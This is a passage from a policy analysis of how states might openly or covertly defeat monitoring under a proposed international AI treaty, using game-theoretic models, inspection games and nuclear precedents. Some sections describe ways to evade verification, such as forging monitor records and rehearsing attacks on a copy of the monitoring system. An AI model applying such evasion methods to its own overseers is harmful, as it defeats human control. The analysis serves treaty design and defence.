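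That judgement comes from the treaty's own proponents, who give no probability. It also assumes that the first count of the world's chips succeeds, and Koopmanschap and Barten see the gap in that count. Finding one small site might not expose the rest. MIRI expects the operators to deny doing anything prohibited, and says only that inspectors may find evidence of a link to the wider network.

### Plan A and its critics

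The scenario *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, which depends heavily on accounting for chips. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

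Keeping pace is hard for a secret project, however. One per cent of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000. If a state could gather that many and use them together, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. That could be tolerable under Plan A, since the state might still be far behind the permitted declared projects, but disastrous under the MIRI draft, which stops everyone at 10^24 FLOP, because the same chips could give the state a considerable lead.

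In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that governments could account for 99 per cent of computing power in the roughly three years the scenario allows. He notes that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. He also rejects the claim that the system would be "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes.

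Online commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised other objections. One feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on giant data centres much less useful. Another replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, so a small laboratory was unlikely to make such a discovery. A third argued that if the American and Chinese governments both learned of such an algorithm, either could probably run it without the other's knowledge. None estimated how likely discovery would be.

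Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites and spies can show the broad outline of a country's computing but cannot reliably establish what its chips are calculating. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, even allowing for rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across scattered sites. An agreement signed before that work was complete would have to rely heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider these the quickest layers of verification to set up, but nobody has established how reliable they are.

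## When a state would choose hidden or open defeat

A state that wants a prohibited system has to weigh speed against secrecy. Open defeat can free its whole fleet of chips at once, while hidden defeat is slower and may be discovered anyway. Whether the state chooses open defeat, hidden defeat or compliance depends largely on its chance of finishing the system before others stop it.

### A model with three options

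Let complying be worth zero to the state, and measure the other outcomes against that. V is the value of finishing the prohibited system. K is the penalty if the other parties stop the project first, which might include sanctions and the loss of data centres. Open defeat has an extra cost, S, because allies and trading partners know from the first day that the state has broken the agreement. The state pays S whether or not it succeeds. The chance of success is s_o for an open defeat and s_c for a hidden, or covert, one. The expected values are:

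open defeat = s_o × V − (1 − s_o) × K − S = s_o(V + K) − K − S

hidden defeat = s_c × V − (1 − s_c) × K = s_c(V + K) − K

Subtracting the hidden value from the open one cancels the separate K. Open defeat therefore beats hidden defeat when:

(s_o − s_c)(V + K) > S

V + K is the difference between winning and losing. Suppose, for illustration, that V and K are both 100 and S is 20. The state will then prefer an open defeat only if its chance of success is more than ten percentage points higher than that of a hidden one. If an open defeat is no more likely to succeed, the state has no reason to choose it.

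Complying beats hidden defeat when s_c is less than K ÷ (V + K), and it beats open defeat when s_o is less than (K + S) ÷ (V + K). In the example, the state complies if a hidden attempt has less than a 50 per cent chance of success and an open one less than 60 per cent. Tripling the penalty to 300 would raise those limits to 75 and 80 per cent.

### How response time changes the choice

The state's chances of success depend on the other parties' response time, R. In the earlier example of fail-closed chips and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, open defeat gave them 6.1 months of warning. The state finishes the run only if they need longer than that to respond.

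A hidden project takes C months, and the verifier discovers it at a rate of h per month. Discovery helps only if it leaves at least R months for the response, so the state has to stay hidden for the first C − R months. The chance that it does so is:

s_c = e^(−h(C − R))

The table uses C = 12 months and h = 0.10, with the same values of V, K and S as before.

| Response time | Chance that open defeat succeeds | Chance that hidden defeat succeeds | Value of open defeat | Value of hidden defeat | Best choice |
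|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 41% | −120 | −19 | Comply |
| 6 months | 0% | 55% | −120 | +10 | Hidden defeat |
| 7 months | 100% | 61% | +80 | +21 | Open defeat |
| 9 months | 100% | 74% | +80 | +48 | Open defeat |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% | +80 | +100 | Hidden defeat |

Slower responses make open defeat more attractive, up to a point. When the others need three months to respond, an open attempt is hopeless and a hidden one has a 41 per cent chance of success, which is too low to be worth the risk if the penalty is as large as the prize. When they need nine months, an open attempt is certain to succeed. K does not deter the state then, because nobody imposes it in time, and the state would hold back only if S were larger than V. When they need about eleven months or more, a hidden attempt is so likely to succeed that the state prefers to hide and avoid S.

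A state that calculates in this way will openly break the chip controls mainly when other states are too slow to use the warning. If they are fast enough, it won't break the controls openly, so a lack of open breaches may mean that the warning system is deterring the state. It could also mean that the state has found a way to cheat in secret.

In practice, the switch at 6.1 months would be less sharp because a state cannot know the response time in advance. Suppose it thinks the others will take either three months or nine. With the example's values, it complies if it puts the chance of a slow response below 28 per cent, breaks the controls secretly if the chance is between 28 and 76 per cent, and breaks them openly only if the chance is higher. Uncertainty therefore favours secrecy, and a government that breaks its controls openly is probably quite confident that the others will respond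 slowly.

Better detection of hidden projects can push a state either way. The next table gives the state's best choice and, in brackets, the chance that a hidden attempt would have succeeded.

| Monthly discovery rate | Response takes 3 months | Response takes 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Hidden defeat (76%) | Hidden defeat (91%) |
| 0.10 | Comply (41%) | Open defeat (74%) |
| 0.30 | Comply (7%) | Open defeat (41%) |

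More inspectors and sensors lead a state that would have cheated secretly to comply if other states respond quickly, or to violate the treaty openly if they respond slowly.

Whether a response is fast enough depends on how much warning open defeat gives. A nine-month response is too slow when the warning is 6.1 months. In the earlier example of a million report-only chips, open defeat gave 11 days of warning for the same run, so even a one-month response would come too late and open defeat would succeed.

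### The covert adversary

The idea of a covert adversary in MIRI's work, one who cheats only when the risk of detection is low, comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell considered parties who want to calculate something together without showing one another their private data. Cryptographers had usually planned for either a semi-honest party, who follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, or a malicious party, who may do anything. Protection against semi-honest parties is often too weak, but protecting against malicious ones takes a lot of computation.

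Aumann and Lindell proposed the covert adversary as a middle case. They thought it described many businesses and governments, which would cheat if they could avoid the embarrassment of being caught. They measured protection by a deterrence factor, the minimum chance that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat.

In their basic method for two parties, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation. The other picks one at random, has it opened and checks it, then uses the copy that is still closed. A party that rigged one copy therefore has a 50 per cent chance of exposure. With ten copies, the chance rises to 90 per cent. Because the method doesn't have to make cheating impossible, it saves a good deal of computing.

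In the state's decision, the deterrence factor corresponds to 1 − s_c, the chance that others discover a hidden project in time. If that chance is 50 per cent, the penalty must be larger than the prize to make cheating unattractive, but at 90 per cent it only has to be more than a ninth of the prize.

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem with detection that comes too late. Aumann and Lindell give three definitions of security, and only the strongest ensures that a cheat who is detected learns nothing. Under the other two, a cheat may obtain the other party's secrets even when the attempt is detected. An AI agreement needs something close to the strongest definition, because a state can keep a copied model after detection.

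The protocol must also avoid accusing an honest party, except with negligible probability. Aumann and Lindell point out that otherwise a real cheat could blame the accusation on a fault in the protocol. Their basic definition may also count stopping partway through as cheating. They argue that an honest party whose computer crashes can restart from saved data, so a crash that also destroyed that data at the critical moment would look highly suspicious.

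Chip monitoring cannot come close to such accuracy, given how often chips fail. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* warns that a state will be less afraid to cheat if it can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, but that a verifier who treats every bug as a violation will soon destroy the agreement. The draft recommends testing the system for typical false alarms before use and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to determine whether an anomaly was due to error or malice.

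Other governments also have to believe the finding. In the original covert model, the party that caught a cheat could not prove it to anyone else, according to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015). A 2012 extension produces a proof that any third party can check. A chip's signed records might serve the same purpose in a treaty. Other governments could not check an intelligence report from an unnamed source, so a state that expected this kind of evidence against it could reasonably assume a smaller K.

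### Why a covert adversary is cheaper to stop

MIRI applied this reasoning to data centres in May 2026. A single discovery exposes a state that must stay hidden, so the verifier can keep adding layers until cheating is no longer worth the risk. For example, if each of five independent layers has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one detects it is 83 per cent.

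The verifier can also leave gaps that are too small for anything useful to get through. MIRI estimates that the parts for one such defence, which would stop a data centre from sending data past the verifier's monitors, would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the chips it protects. Nobody has built a prototype yet, and the estimate comes from a three-week survey and excludes the cost of guards and inspections.

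Some of the deterrence is psychological. MIRI suggests telling the state the minimum sensitivity of the verifier's sensors but not their actual sensitivity. Inspectors might also take away a few machines and dismantle them, leaving the state to guess what they could find.

All of this depends on the state caring whether anyone finds out. The system overview assumes that members of an agreement would want to hide any violation, even in the worst case. Aumann and Lindell are more careful, expecting cheats to weigh the risk of exposure against the benefit. They say that nobody can assume cheats would avoid exposure "at any price". In the example above, a state facing a nine-month response would willingly accept exposure.

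The five layers would record that breakout in detail but do nothing to slow it. Measures that would delay an open violator, such as locks inside the chips, are harder to build or negotiate. MIRI's argument is good for a treaty whose members can respond quickly. If they cannot, the easier defences cover only violations that a determined state would no longer bother to hide.

Even a state that no longer cares about its reputation should worry about failure. It is vulnerable until the system is finished, and in the three-month case the other states would stop it. Open defeat is therefore attractive only when the state believes it can finish before the others stop it, or when it has much less to lose than they think.

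Success might also reduce S, which includes sanctions and broken alliances that may last for years, because a state with a decisively superior AI might be able to prevent other countries from imposing these penalties. Daley thinks that a country expecting a lasting, decisive advantage from its lead would have no incentive to accept monitoring. He considers mutual warning most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. But a government can change its mind after it signs. If a new result convinced it that a short lead would become permanent, V would rise sharply while K stayed the same.

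### Inspection games

A fixed discovery rate also leaves out the verifier's own choices, which game theorists have studied since the arms control debates of the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps a legal obligation that it may want to break. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that ideally leads the other party to obey.

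Looking for a cheating state differs from looking for faulty chips because the state will choose a day when nobody is looking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore starts from an ordinary statistical test and turns it into a game between two players.

A very small version has one data centre and one month. An inspection always exposes cheating in time to stop it. The verifier loses 5 if it inspects and 100 if cheating goes unnoticed. The state's values for V and K are 100 each, as before.

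| | State complies | State cheats in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | verifier −5, state 0 | verifier −5, state −100 |
| Verifier stays at home | verifier 0, state 0 | verifier −100, state +100 |

If the verifier always inspects, the state complies, and the inspections seem a waste of money. But if the verifier then stops inspecting, the state cheats. The only stable outcome is a mixed strategy, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The verifier inspects half the time, so the state can expect to gain nothing by cheating. The state cheats 5 per cent of the time, the rate at which the expected benefit of an inspection equals its cost. The model is useful even if the government doesn't choose at random, because the 5 per cent can also represent the verifier's uncertainty about a government that has already decided whether to cheat.

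If the penalty K rises from 100 to 300 in this game, the verifier needs to inspect only a quarter of the time, but the state still cheats 5 per cent of the time. The higher penalty saves the verifier money without reducing cheating. Cheaper inspections would reduce it. If each cost 1 instead of 5, the state would cheat 1 per cent of the time.

The verifier does better still if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose the treaty requires it to inspect 51 per cent of the time, on dates chosen by lottery. Cheating is now worth −2 to the state, so it complies. The verifier's expected loss is then about 2.6 a month, all from inspections, compared with 5 in the uncommitted game. Game theorists call this advantage inspector leadership. It is a reason to write inspection rates into the agreement, where a government cannot cut them after a few years without incident.

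However, this small game doesn't let the state cheat openly. Randomizing inspection dates won't deter a government that plans to shut inspectors out. If the response takes nine months, the committed verifier makes secret cheating worth −2 to the state, but open defeat is still worth +80, so inspections and response plans have to improve together.

### How states have pursued nuclear weapons

No state has yet had to choose how to defeat treaty controls on AI chips, but many have had to choose how to pursue nuclear weapons. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Vipin Narang (2017) argues that a state's method affects its chance of success. He describes four strategies, which correspond roughly to the choices a state would have under an AI agreement.

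| Nuclear strategy | What the state does | Nearest equivalent with covered chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | Builds the bomb openly, as fast as it can | Open defeat |
| Hiding | Builds it in secret | Hidden defeat |
| Sheltered pursuit | Builds it while a major power protects it | Defeat that a powerful ally tolerates |
| Hedging | Develops the means but stops short of a bomb | Compliance with preparations for a fast breakout |

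Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, attributes much of the choice to fear of preventive action by other countries. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022) sets out the sequence. A state will hedge if it faces no serious threat, has a great power's guarantee, or lacks agreement at home. If none of these applies, it will sprint if others cannot stop it by military or economic means. If they could, it will look for a protector, or hide if it can't find one. This resembles the response-time argument, in which a state also acts openly when it expects prevention to fail.

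At least 29 countries have made some effort towards nuclear weapons, according to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear*. Nineteen tried to build a bomb and ten succeeded. Ten states tried to build one in secret, and only South Africa managed it, according to Switzer's (2024) review, *Seeking The Bomb*. Narang thinks South Africa's location helped, because American intelligence had little coverage of the southern hemisphere.

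If a leader had known the chance of success was one in ten, hiding would have been worthwhile only if the penalty was less than a ninth of the prize. Perhaps the leaders overestimated their chances. Narang offers another explanation, that they often expect to lose the programme but keep power. Some were right, though Iraq's and Libya's rulers later fell after American military action. A treaty that threatens to destroy a state's secret data centre may likewise frighten its leaders less than the drafters hope.

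The one-in-ten figure is also not a discovery rate for AI projects. Enrichment plants and reactors are specialised facilities, whereas a hidden AI run could take place in a data centre the state has already declared. Some nuclear programmes may be missing from the count because their governments abandoned them before anyone noticed.

Sprinting worked for the countries that could do it, but Switzer notes that only major powers can, and they all already have nuclear weapons. Shaw reports that Narang therefore expects most future nuclear proliferators to hide. An AI agreement might go differently because its main parties would be the United States and China, which are hard to coerce and are much more like the sprinters than like Libya or Syria. But most of the sprinters built their first weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, so they faced no penalty for breaking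 a treaty. Each party to an AI agreement would also face a rival able to do it serious harm.

A great power might protect a smaller state that openly defeats the controls. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons while a great power that could have stopped them put other interests first. For example, the United States needed Pakistan's help during the Soviet war in Afghanistan. In the model, a protector lengthens R by blocking sanctions and reduces K by softening them, which could make open defeat possible for a state that could not manage it alone.

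MIT News reports that Narang's theory correctly predicts more than 85 per cent of historical cases, but Narang developed it by studying those cases, so this is weaker evidence than successful forecasts would be. Switzer calls the theory a heuristic and finds it partly circular, because it assumes that a state has decided to seek the bomb and only then considers whether that state faces a threat. Shaw adds that it leaves out countries that never seriously considered nuclear weapons. It therefore cannot explain why most countries comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the behaviour that designers of an AI agreement would most want to reproduce.

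### What the model leaves out

The simple model assumes that either kind of defeat leads to the same system. But a state may need its whole fleet. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about nine and a half months. To complete it secretly within a year, the state would have to divert 79 per cent of its chips. If it could secretly use only 8 per cent, the run would take ten years. A project that large has to be open, which would give the others nearly eleven months of warning.

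Urgency also favours open defeat. Suppose the prize loses half its value every six months because rivals are catching up. The open project in the example takes about six months and the hidden one takes twelve, so an open success is worth half the original prize and a hidden success only a quarter.

Fear of a rival can also make compliance less attractive. The model gives compliance a value of zero, but a government that suspects the other side of cheating may expect a heavy loss if it does nothing. If it puts that loss at 50, the hidden attempt worth −19 becomes its best choice even when the others can respond in three months. This can happen even if neither government wants a breakout, as long as each believes the other is attempting one.

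A state may also break the controls to bargain, in which case it wants others to notice. Hedgers have used the threat of acquiring nuclear weapons in a similar way. Shaw describes how Japanese leaders publicly raised the possibility of going nuclear whenever their security situation changed, and how the United States responded each time by reaffirming its protection. Japan broke no controls to achieve this, so a state that disconnected a data centre would be taking a greater risk. But if it expected to win concessions worth 30 and S was 20, the move would be worthwhile even with no chance of finishing the prohibited system.

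Lawful withdrawal is a fourth option. It avoids most of S, but the MIRI draft requires a year's notice, so a state would choose it only if it expected the coalition to do nothing or to take more than a year to respond.

The choice also depends on whether the state trusts its own method of defeating the controls. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a state could test an attack in secret on a copy of the monitoring system and would use it only if it proved reliable. At a real site, a hidden attack would still have to get past every layer at once, on every attempt, and make the monitors produce plausible records. An open attack doesn't need to forge records, and it can fail on some of the chips without ruining the plan.

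If the state thought its forged records had only an 80 per cent chance of holding up, a hidden defeat would succeed 33 per cent of the time with a three-month response and 59 per cent of the time with a nine-month one. Secrecy about the verifier's sensors makes the state less confident in its forgeries and, where the response is slow, makes open defeat more appealing.

### Preparing in secret, then acting openly

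The largest omission is that a state can combine hidden and open defeat. For example, in the prepared breakout described earlier, the state first practices in secret on a few chips.

Suppose the response takes five and a half months. An unprepared open defeat fails because it gives 6.1 months of warning, while a hidden defeat has a 52 per cent chance of success. The state could instead spend four months secretly learning to defeat the locks and practising the rewiring before it breaks the controls openly. At a discovery rate of 0.03 per month, it has an 89 per cent chance of keeping these preparations hidden. On the earlier figures, they save 37 days after the open break and cut the warning to 4.9 months, so the state succeeds if nobody discovers them. A verifier that found no large hidden project might keep believing that the controls were working until a few months before the state reached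 its goal.

Hedging can achieve part of this without any violation. A state may lawfully train engineers, write software and buy network cables, which would speed up a later breakout. MIT News quotes Narang as saying that hedgers put the pieces in place so that they can move quickly if they decide to. Some hedging states may intend to comply and want only a safeguard against a rival's breakout, but their preparations still shorten the warning time.

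A state can also begin a full hidden project and switch to open defeat when the verifier discovers it. The hidden project in the example needs about 40 per cent of the fleet for a year. If the verifier discovers it after six months, the remaining half of the training would take another six months at the old pace, but about 72 days on the whole fleet. A response that takes three months would arrive too late.

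To stop the state, the verifier would have to discover the project within about the first four and a half months. The state's chance of success rises from 41 to 64 per cent, enough to make cheating more attractive than complying under the example's values, even after allowing for S. This assumes that the state can switch its remaining chips over immediately, which is realistic only if it has a method that works quickly across the whole fleet. Even so, governments that uncover a hidden project cannot assume that it will continue at the same pace, and would have to plan for how soon the state could finish using every chip it has.

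## What other parties can do once the alarm is raised

In January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were arguing about inspections for a nuclear test ban, and he asked what they would do if an inspector found a violation. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, calls this the fundamental question of arms control compliance.

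Iklé (1960) had argued a year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He considered four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the position that country would have held without the agreement, and measures that go further.

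Harding (2021), in *Bad Idea*, criticises "deterrence by detection", the hope that watching an adversary closely will discourage it. Harding argues that the watchers lack both the technical means and a credible will to respond. Better chips might supply the technical means for an AI agreement, but governments would have to supply the will to respond, and their record of responding to nuclear violations is mixed.

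### Two open breaks

North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon under a 1994 agreement with the United States. By late 2002 that agreement was collapsing. Washington had accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the consortium that supplied it with fuel oil had suspended deliveries. On 12 December, North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. It asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras and said it would act alone if the agency did not, according to the IAEA (2002). The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, replied the same day and proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts.

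Nine days later North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor, the IAEA (2002) announced. It then opened the pond that held some 8,000 spent fuel rods, and by 24 December it had also cut most of the seals at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants, according to the IAEA (2002). The IAEA later recalled that officials had covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. Officials also told the inspectors to leave the country, and the IAEA scheduled their departure for 31 December (IAEA, 2002).

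The signal was about as clear as a verifier could get, and it came early. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that North Korea could extract plutonium from the rods within weeks. Senator Joe Biden thought the country could build four or five more weapons within a year.

The response was slow. On 6 January 2003 the IAEA demanded that North Korea readmit the inspectors, and ElBaradei said he would report to the UN Security Council if North Korea kept refusing, according to PBS (2003). Four days later North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as RFE/RL (2003) reported. The agency referred the case to the Security Council in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions. China opposed them, the United States was about to invade Iraq, and an attack on Yongbyon would have put Seoul at risk from North Korean artillery. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October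 2006, three years and nine months after it cut the first seals. The Council imposed sanctions within a week, but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, these did not make North Korea give up its programme.

Iran reduced monitoring in stages. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra inspection measures and kept the recordings from the IAEA's cameras to itself. In June 2022, when the agency's board censured Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras. Some inspections continued, so the IAEA could still measure the enriched uranium that Iran declared, but it lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

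While the other governments negotiated, added sanctions and passed resolutions, Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The 2015 deal had set Iran's breakout time at a year or more, but by an American estimate in 2024 it had fallen to one or two weeks. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how inspections might resume, but UN sanctions returned later that month. In November, after the board demanded an account of its uranium stockpile, Iran declared the September agreement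 void. The IAEA had not been able to verify the stockpile since the attacks began.

Iran's most complete break with the inspectors therefore came after the use of force. The bombing damaged the enrichment plants, but it also deprived the outside world of its best source of information about the remaining material. North Korea's break also followed a penalty, the loss of its fuel oil. A verifier that punishes a suspected violation should expect the state to shut out the monitors, and should collect the evidence it needs before imposing the punishment.

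### Two hidden sites

Syria built a reactor in its eastern desert, inside a plain square building that hid its purpose. Israel obtained photographs of the interior in early 2007 and showed them to the United States that spring. American analysts were confident that the building contained a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to attack and proposed diplomacy. Israel, acting alone, bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before it had started operating. The IAEA concluded only in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

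Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, had a much longer history. Western intelligence agencies had watched the construction for some time when Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, apparently because it realised they knew. The American, British and French leaders announced the discovery a few days later, before the plant was running. The Security Council tightened sanctions in June 2010, but Iran began enriching there about eighteen months later. The 2015 nuclear deal stopped enrichment at Fordow until Iran resumed it in 2019. American aircraft bombed the plant in June 2025.

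| Case | When others learned of it | What they did | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's broken seals (open) | December 2002, within hours | Talks; UN sanctions in October 2006 | First nuclear test in October 2006 |
| Iran's reduced monitoring (open) | February 2021, immediately | Talks, sanctions and resolutions; air strikes in June 2025 | Plants damaged, uranium unaccounted for in late 2025 |
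| Syria's reactor (hidden) | Early 2007, when it was nearly complete | Israeli air strike in September 2007 | Destroyed |
| Fordow (hidden) | By 2009, before it operated | Sanctions from 2010, a deal in 2015, air strikes in 2025 | Ran, stopped, resumed and was bombed |

The quickest decisive response was to Syria's hidden reactor and the slowest was to North Korea's open break, which is a reason to doubt that an open alarm will bring a prompt response. In each case, the response depended heavily on what other parties could do at an acceptable risk. Syria's reactor stood above ground in a country that could not easily retaliate, while North Korea could retaliate by shelling Seoul, a city of ten million people.

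### What the cases cannot show

Four selected cases cannot establish whether open or hidden violations bring faster responses. Two of the four come from one country, and its open and hidden activities affected each other. The targets also differed in how well they could defend themselves and which great powers protected them, so nobody can separate the effect of openness from these other factors.

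The selection also leaves out cases where deterrence worked. If a government considered expelling inspectors but decided against it because it expected a strong response, there are no broken seals to study. Hidden sites that nobody found are missing too.

Other historical cases would give a different picture. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) studies Iraq, North Korea, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. It asks the same twelve questions about each, including what the violator hoped to gain and what consequences it expected. The radar broke a treaty limiting missile defences. American satellites found it in 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. Patient diplomatic pressure worked there, although it took years and a new Soviet leader.

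Other parties may not have years to respond to an AI breakout. North Korea still had to separate plutonium, design a weapon and build it. In the earlier example of report-only chips, a state with 100,000 of them would finish a 10^26 FLOP run 26 days after the verifier reached its conclusion. If the case moved at the same pace as North Korea's, it would not have reached the Security Council by then.

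A late response is less useful because a finished model can be copied, and bombs that could destroy a reactor could not destroy every copy. Iran's missing uranium poses a related problem because it fits into containers that a few trucks could carry, although Iran cannot duplicate it.

Developers also save copies of a model regularly during training, so that a fault does not wipe out the whole run. Suppose a state is 100 days into the 145-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP when an air strike destroys its data centre. If it has kept a copy elsewhere, it still has about 69 per cent of the work. With 20,000 hidden H100-equivalents it could finish the rest in seven or eight months, and the partly trained model might already be useful. The other parties would therefore do better to act while the state is still unlocking and rewiring its chips, before there is a model to copy.

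### What each response could achieve, and how soon

The responses proposed for AI range from a visit to an air strike. The 24-hour figure in the table comes from the MIRI draft. The other times are rough judgements based on the nuclear cases and the earlier examples.

| Response | Time before it starts | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | 24 hours after approval | None directly, but it can settle what is happening |
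| Sanctions | Days to months | Little for months or years |
| Cutting off chips and services | Hours to days | Immediate for rented computing abroad; slight for chips the state has unlocked |
| Resuming one's own development | Days, if the chips are ready | None; it offsets the advantage |
| Sabotage | Hours if prepared, otherwise months or years | Delay, of uncertain length |
| Military force | Days if forces are in place | Stops work at known sites, but not at hidden ones |

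Inspection is the least demanding response and should usually come first. Inspectors can end the crisis in a day if the cause is a broken network switch. If the state refuses to admit them, the other parties gain significant evidence about its intentions.

A state has to weigh the economic damage from sanctions before it breaks the controls. Sanctions are much less useful for stopping a training run in progress, because they harm factories and banks gradually. A government that has decided to accept the damage can finish the run before it builds up.

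Cutting off chip supplies would do little to a state that already has a full data centre. At the 9 per cent annual failure rate assumed earlier, a fleet without spare chips would lose under 4 per cent of its capacity in 145 days. Foreign suppliers could also stop software updates and repairs, which might cause more trouble, though a prepared state would have stored parts. A cutoff works best if the state rents some of its computing from companies abroad, because those companies can close the accounts the same day. It would also work immediately on fail-closed chips that the state had not yet unlocked, since the verifier could stop renewing their licences.

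A rival could instead resume its own development, which is close to what Iklé meant by restoring the situation that would have existed without an agreement. In the earlier example of fail-closed chips, a state breaks the controls on day 0 and finishes a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on day 189. If the rival has an equal fleet in a working cluster and the verifier licenses it for training on day 3, the rival finishes on day 148, 41 days before the violator. If the chips are report-only, the violator starts at once and finishes on day 145, three days before the rival.

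Offsetting therefore needs much less warning than stopping. Whether it counts as a success depends on the purpose of the agreement. Daley considers an arrangement in which both countries keep developing AI and want only to avoid surprise. A prompt counter-effort would serve that aim well. MIRI's drafters believe that superintelligence built by anyone would probably kill everyone, so for them a second forbidden run would add a second danger of the same kind.

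The United States and Israel reportedly used malicious software called Stuxnet to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme by destroying centrifuges. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and Iran replaced the machines. An attacker that already had access to a data centre's control systems could act much sooner, but it would have to gain that access while everyone was still complying with the treaty. If anyone found out, trust would suffer.

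Military force is quick only if it is prepared in advance. Israel struck Iran one day after the IAEA board's finding in June 2025 because it had planned the operation long before. A coalition without plans would probably need weeks to choose targets and agree on the risks. An air strike on a data centre in the United States or China, the two countries whose breakout would matter most, would be an attack on a nuclear-armed power.

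### The draft agreement's procedure

Scher and colleagues have written much of this sequence into their draft. A party with a concern notifies the suspected party, the director-general and the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The suspected party must acknowledge the inquiry within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The drafters took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they suspect that even five may be too long.

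If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can order a challenge inspection. The suspected party then has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

If a party waits five days for an answer and one more for access, the state has six days, even if the Council decides instantly. In that time, 100,000 unlocked H100-equivalents could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the limit. A party can avoid the five-day wait by requesting an inspection immediately, and it should do so when the cluster is large.

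The Council's voting rule could cause a longer delay, because an inspection needs consensus and the Council's first members are the United States and China. If either is the suspect, it can apparently block the inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled their inspections, a challenge inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within twelve hours to stop it. Even so, no member has ever asked for one, perhaps because a wrong accusation is embarrassing. Under an AI agreement, governments would need to get used to asking for inspections, for example by making a few visits a year routine.

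When the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They are a last resort. Except in emergencies, parties should first try trade and financial restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

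A party may take Protective Actions without the Council's permission, but it needs "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to. It must publish a statement of its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it may not use the operation to seize territory or overthrow a government. The Council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise in advance not to treat a measured action as aggression, though a state that has just openly defeated its chip controls might not feel bound by that promise.

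This arrangement lets one party act alone, as Israel did in Syria after an ally doubted the evidence. It removes the veto and makes the threat more believable. It also lets the most nervous party decide when the evidence is good enough.

The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so accusers do not have to prove what the violator intended. But a state that has disconnected its chips may not have developed anything yet, in which case the presumption would not apply. The accuser would then have to spend the weeks when a response would do most good arguing that the state "imminently intends" to start. The drafters could close this gap by stating that deliberately disabling chip controls, or refusing to let inspectors examine silent chips, creates the same presumption.

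Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres to permanently disable the chips, require several parties to approve every licence, or move important clusters to third countries that could confiscate them. Preparing the response in advance would save time later. However, a state that defeats the controls on its chips may also defeat the switches and licences. Confiscating clusters abroad does not depend on technical controls, but few governments would put their most valuable computers where others could seize them.

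### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

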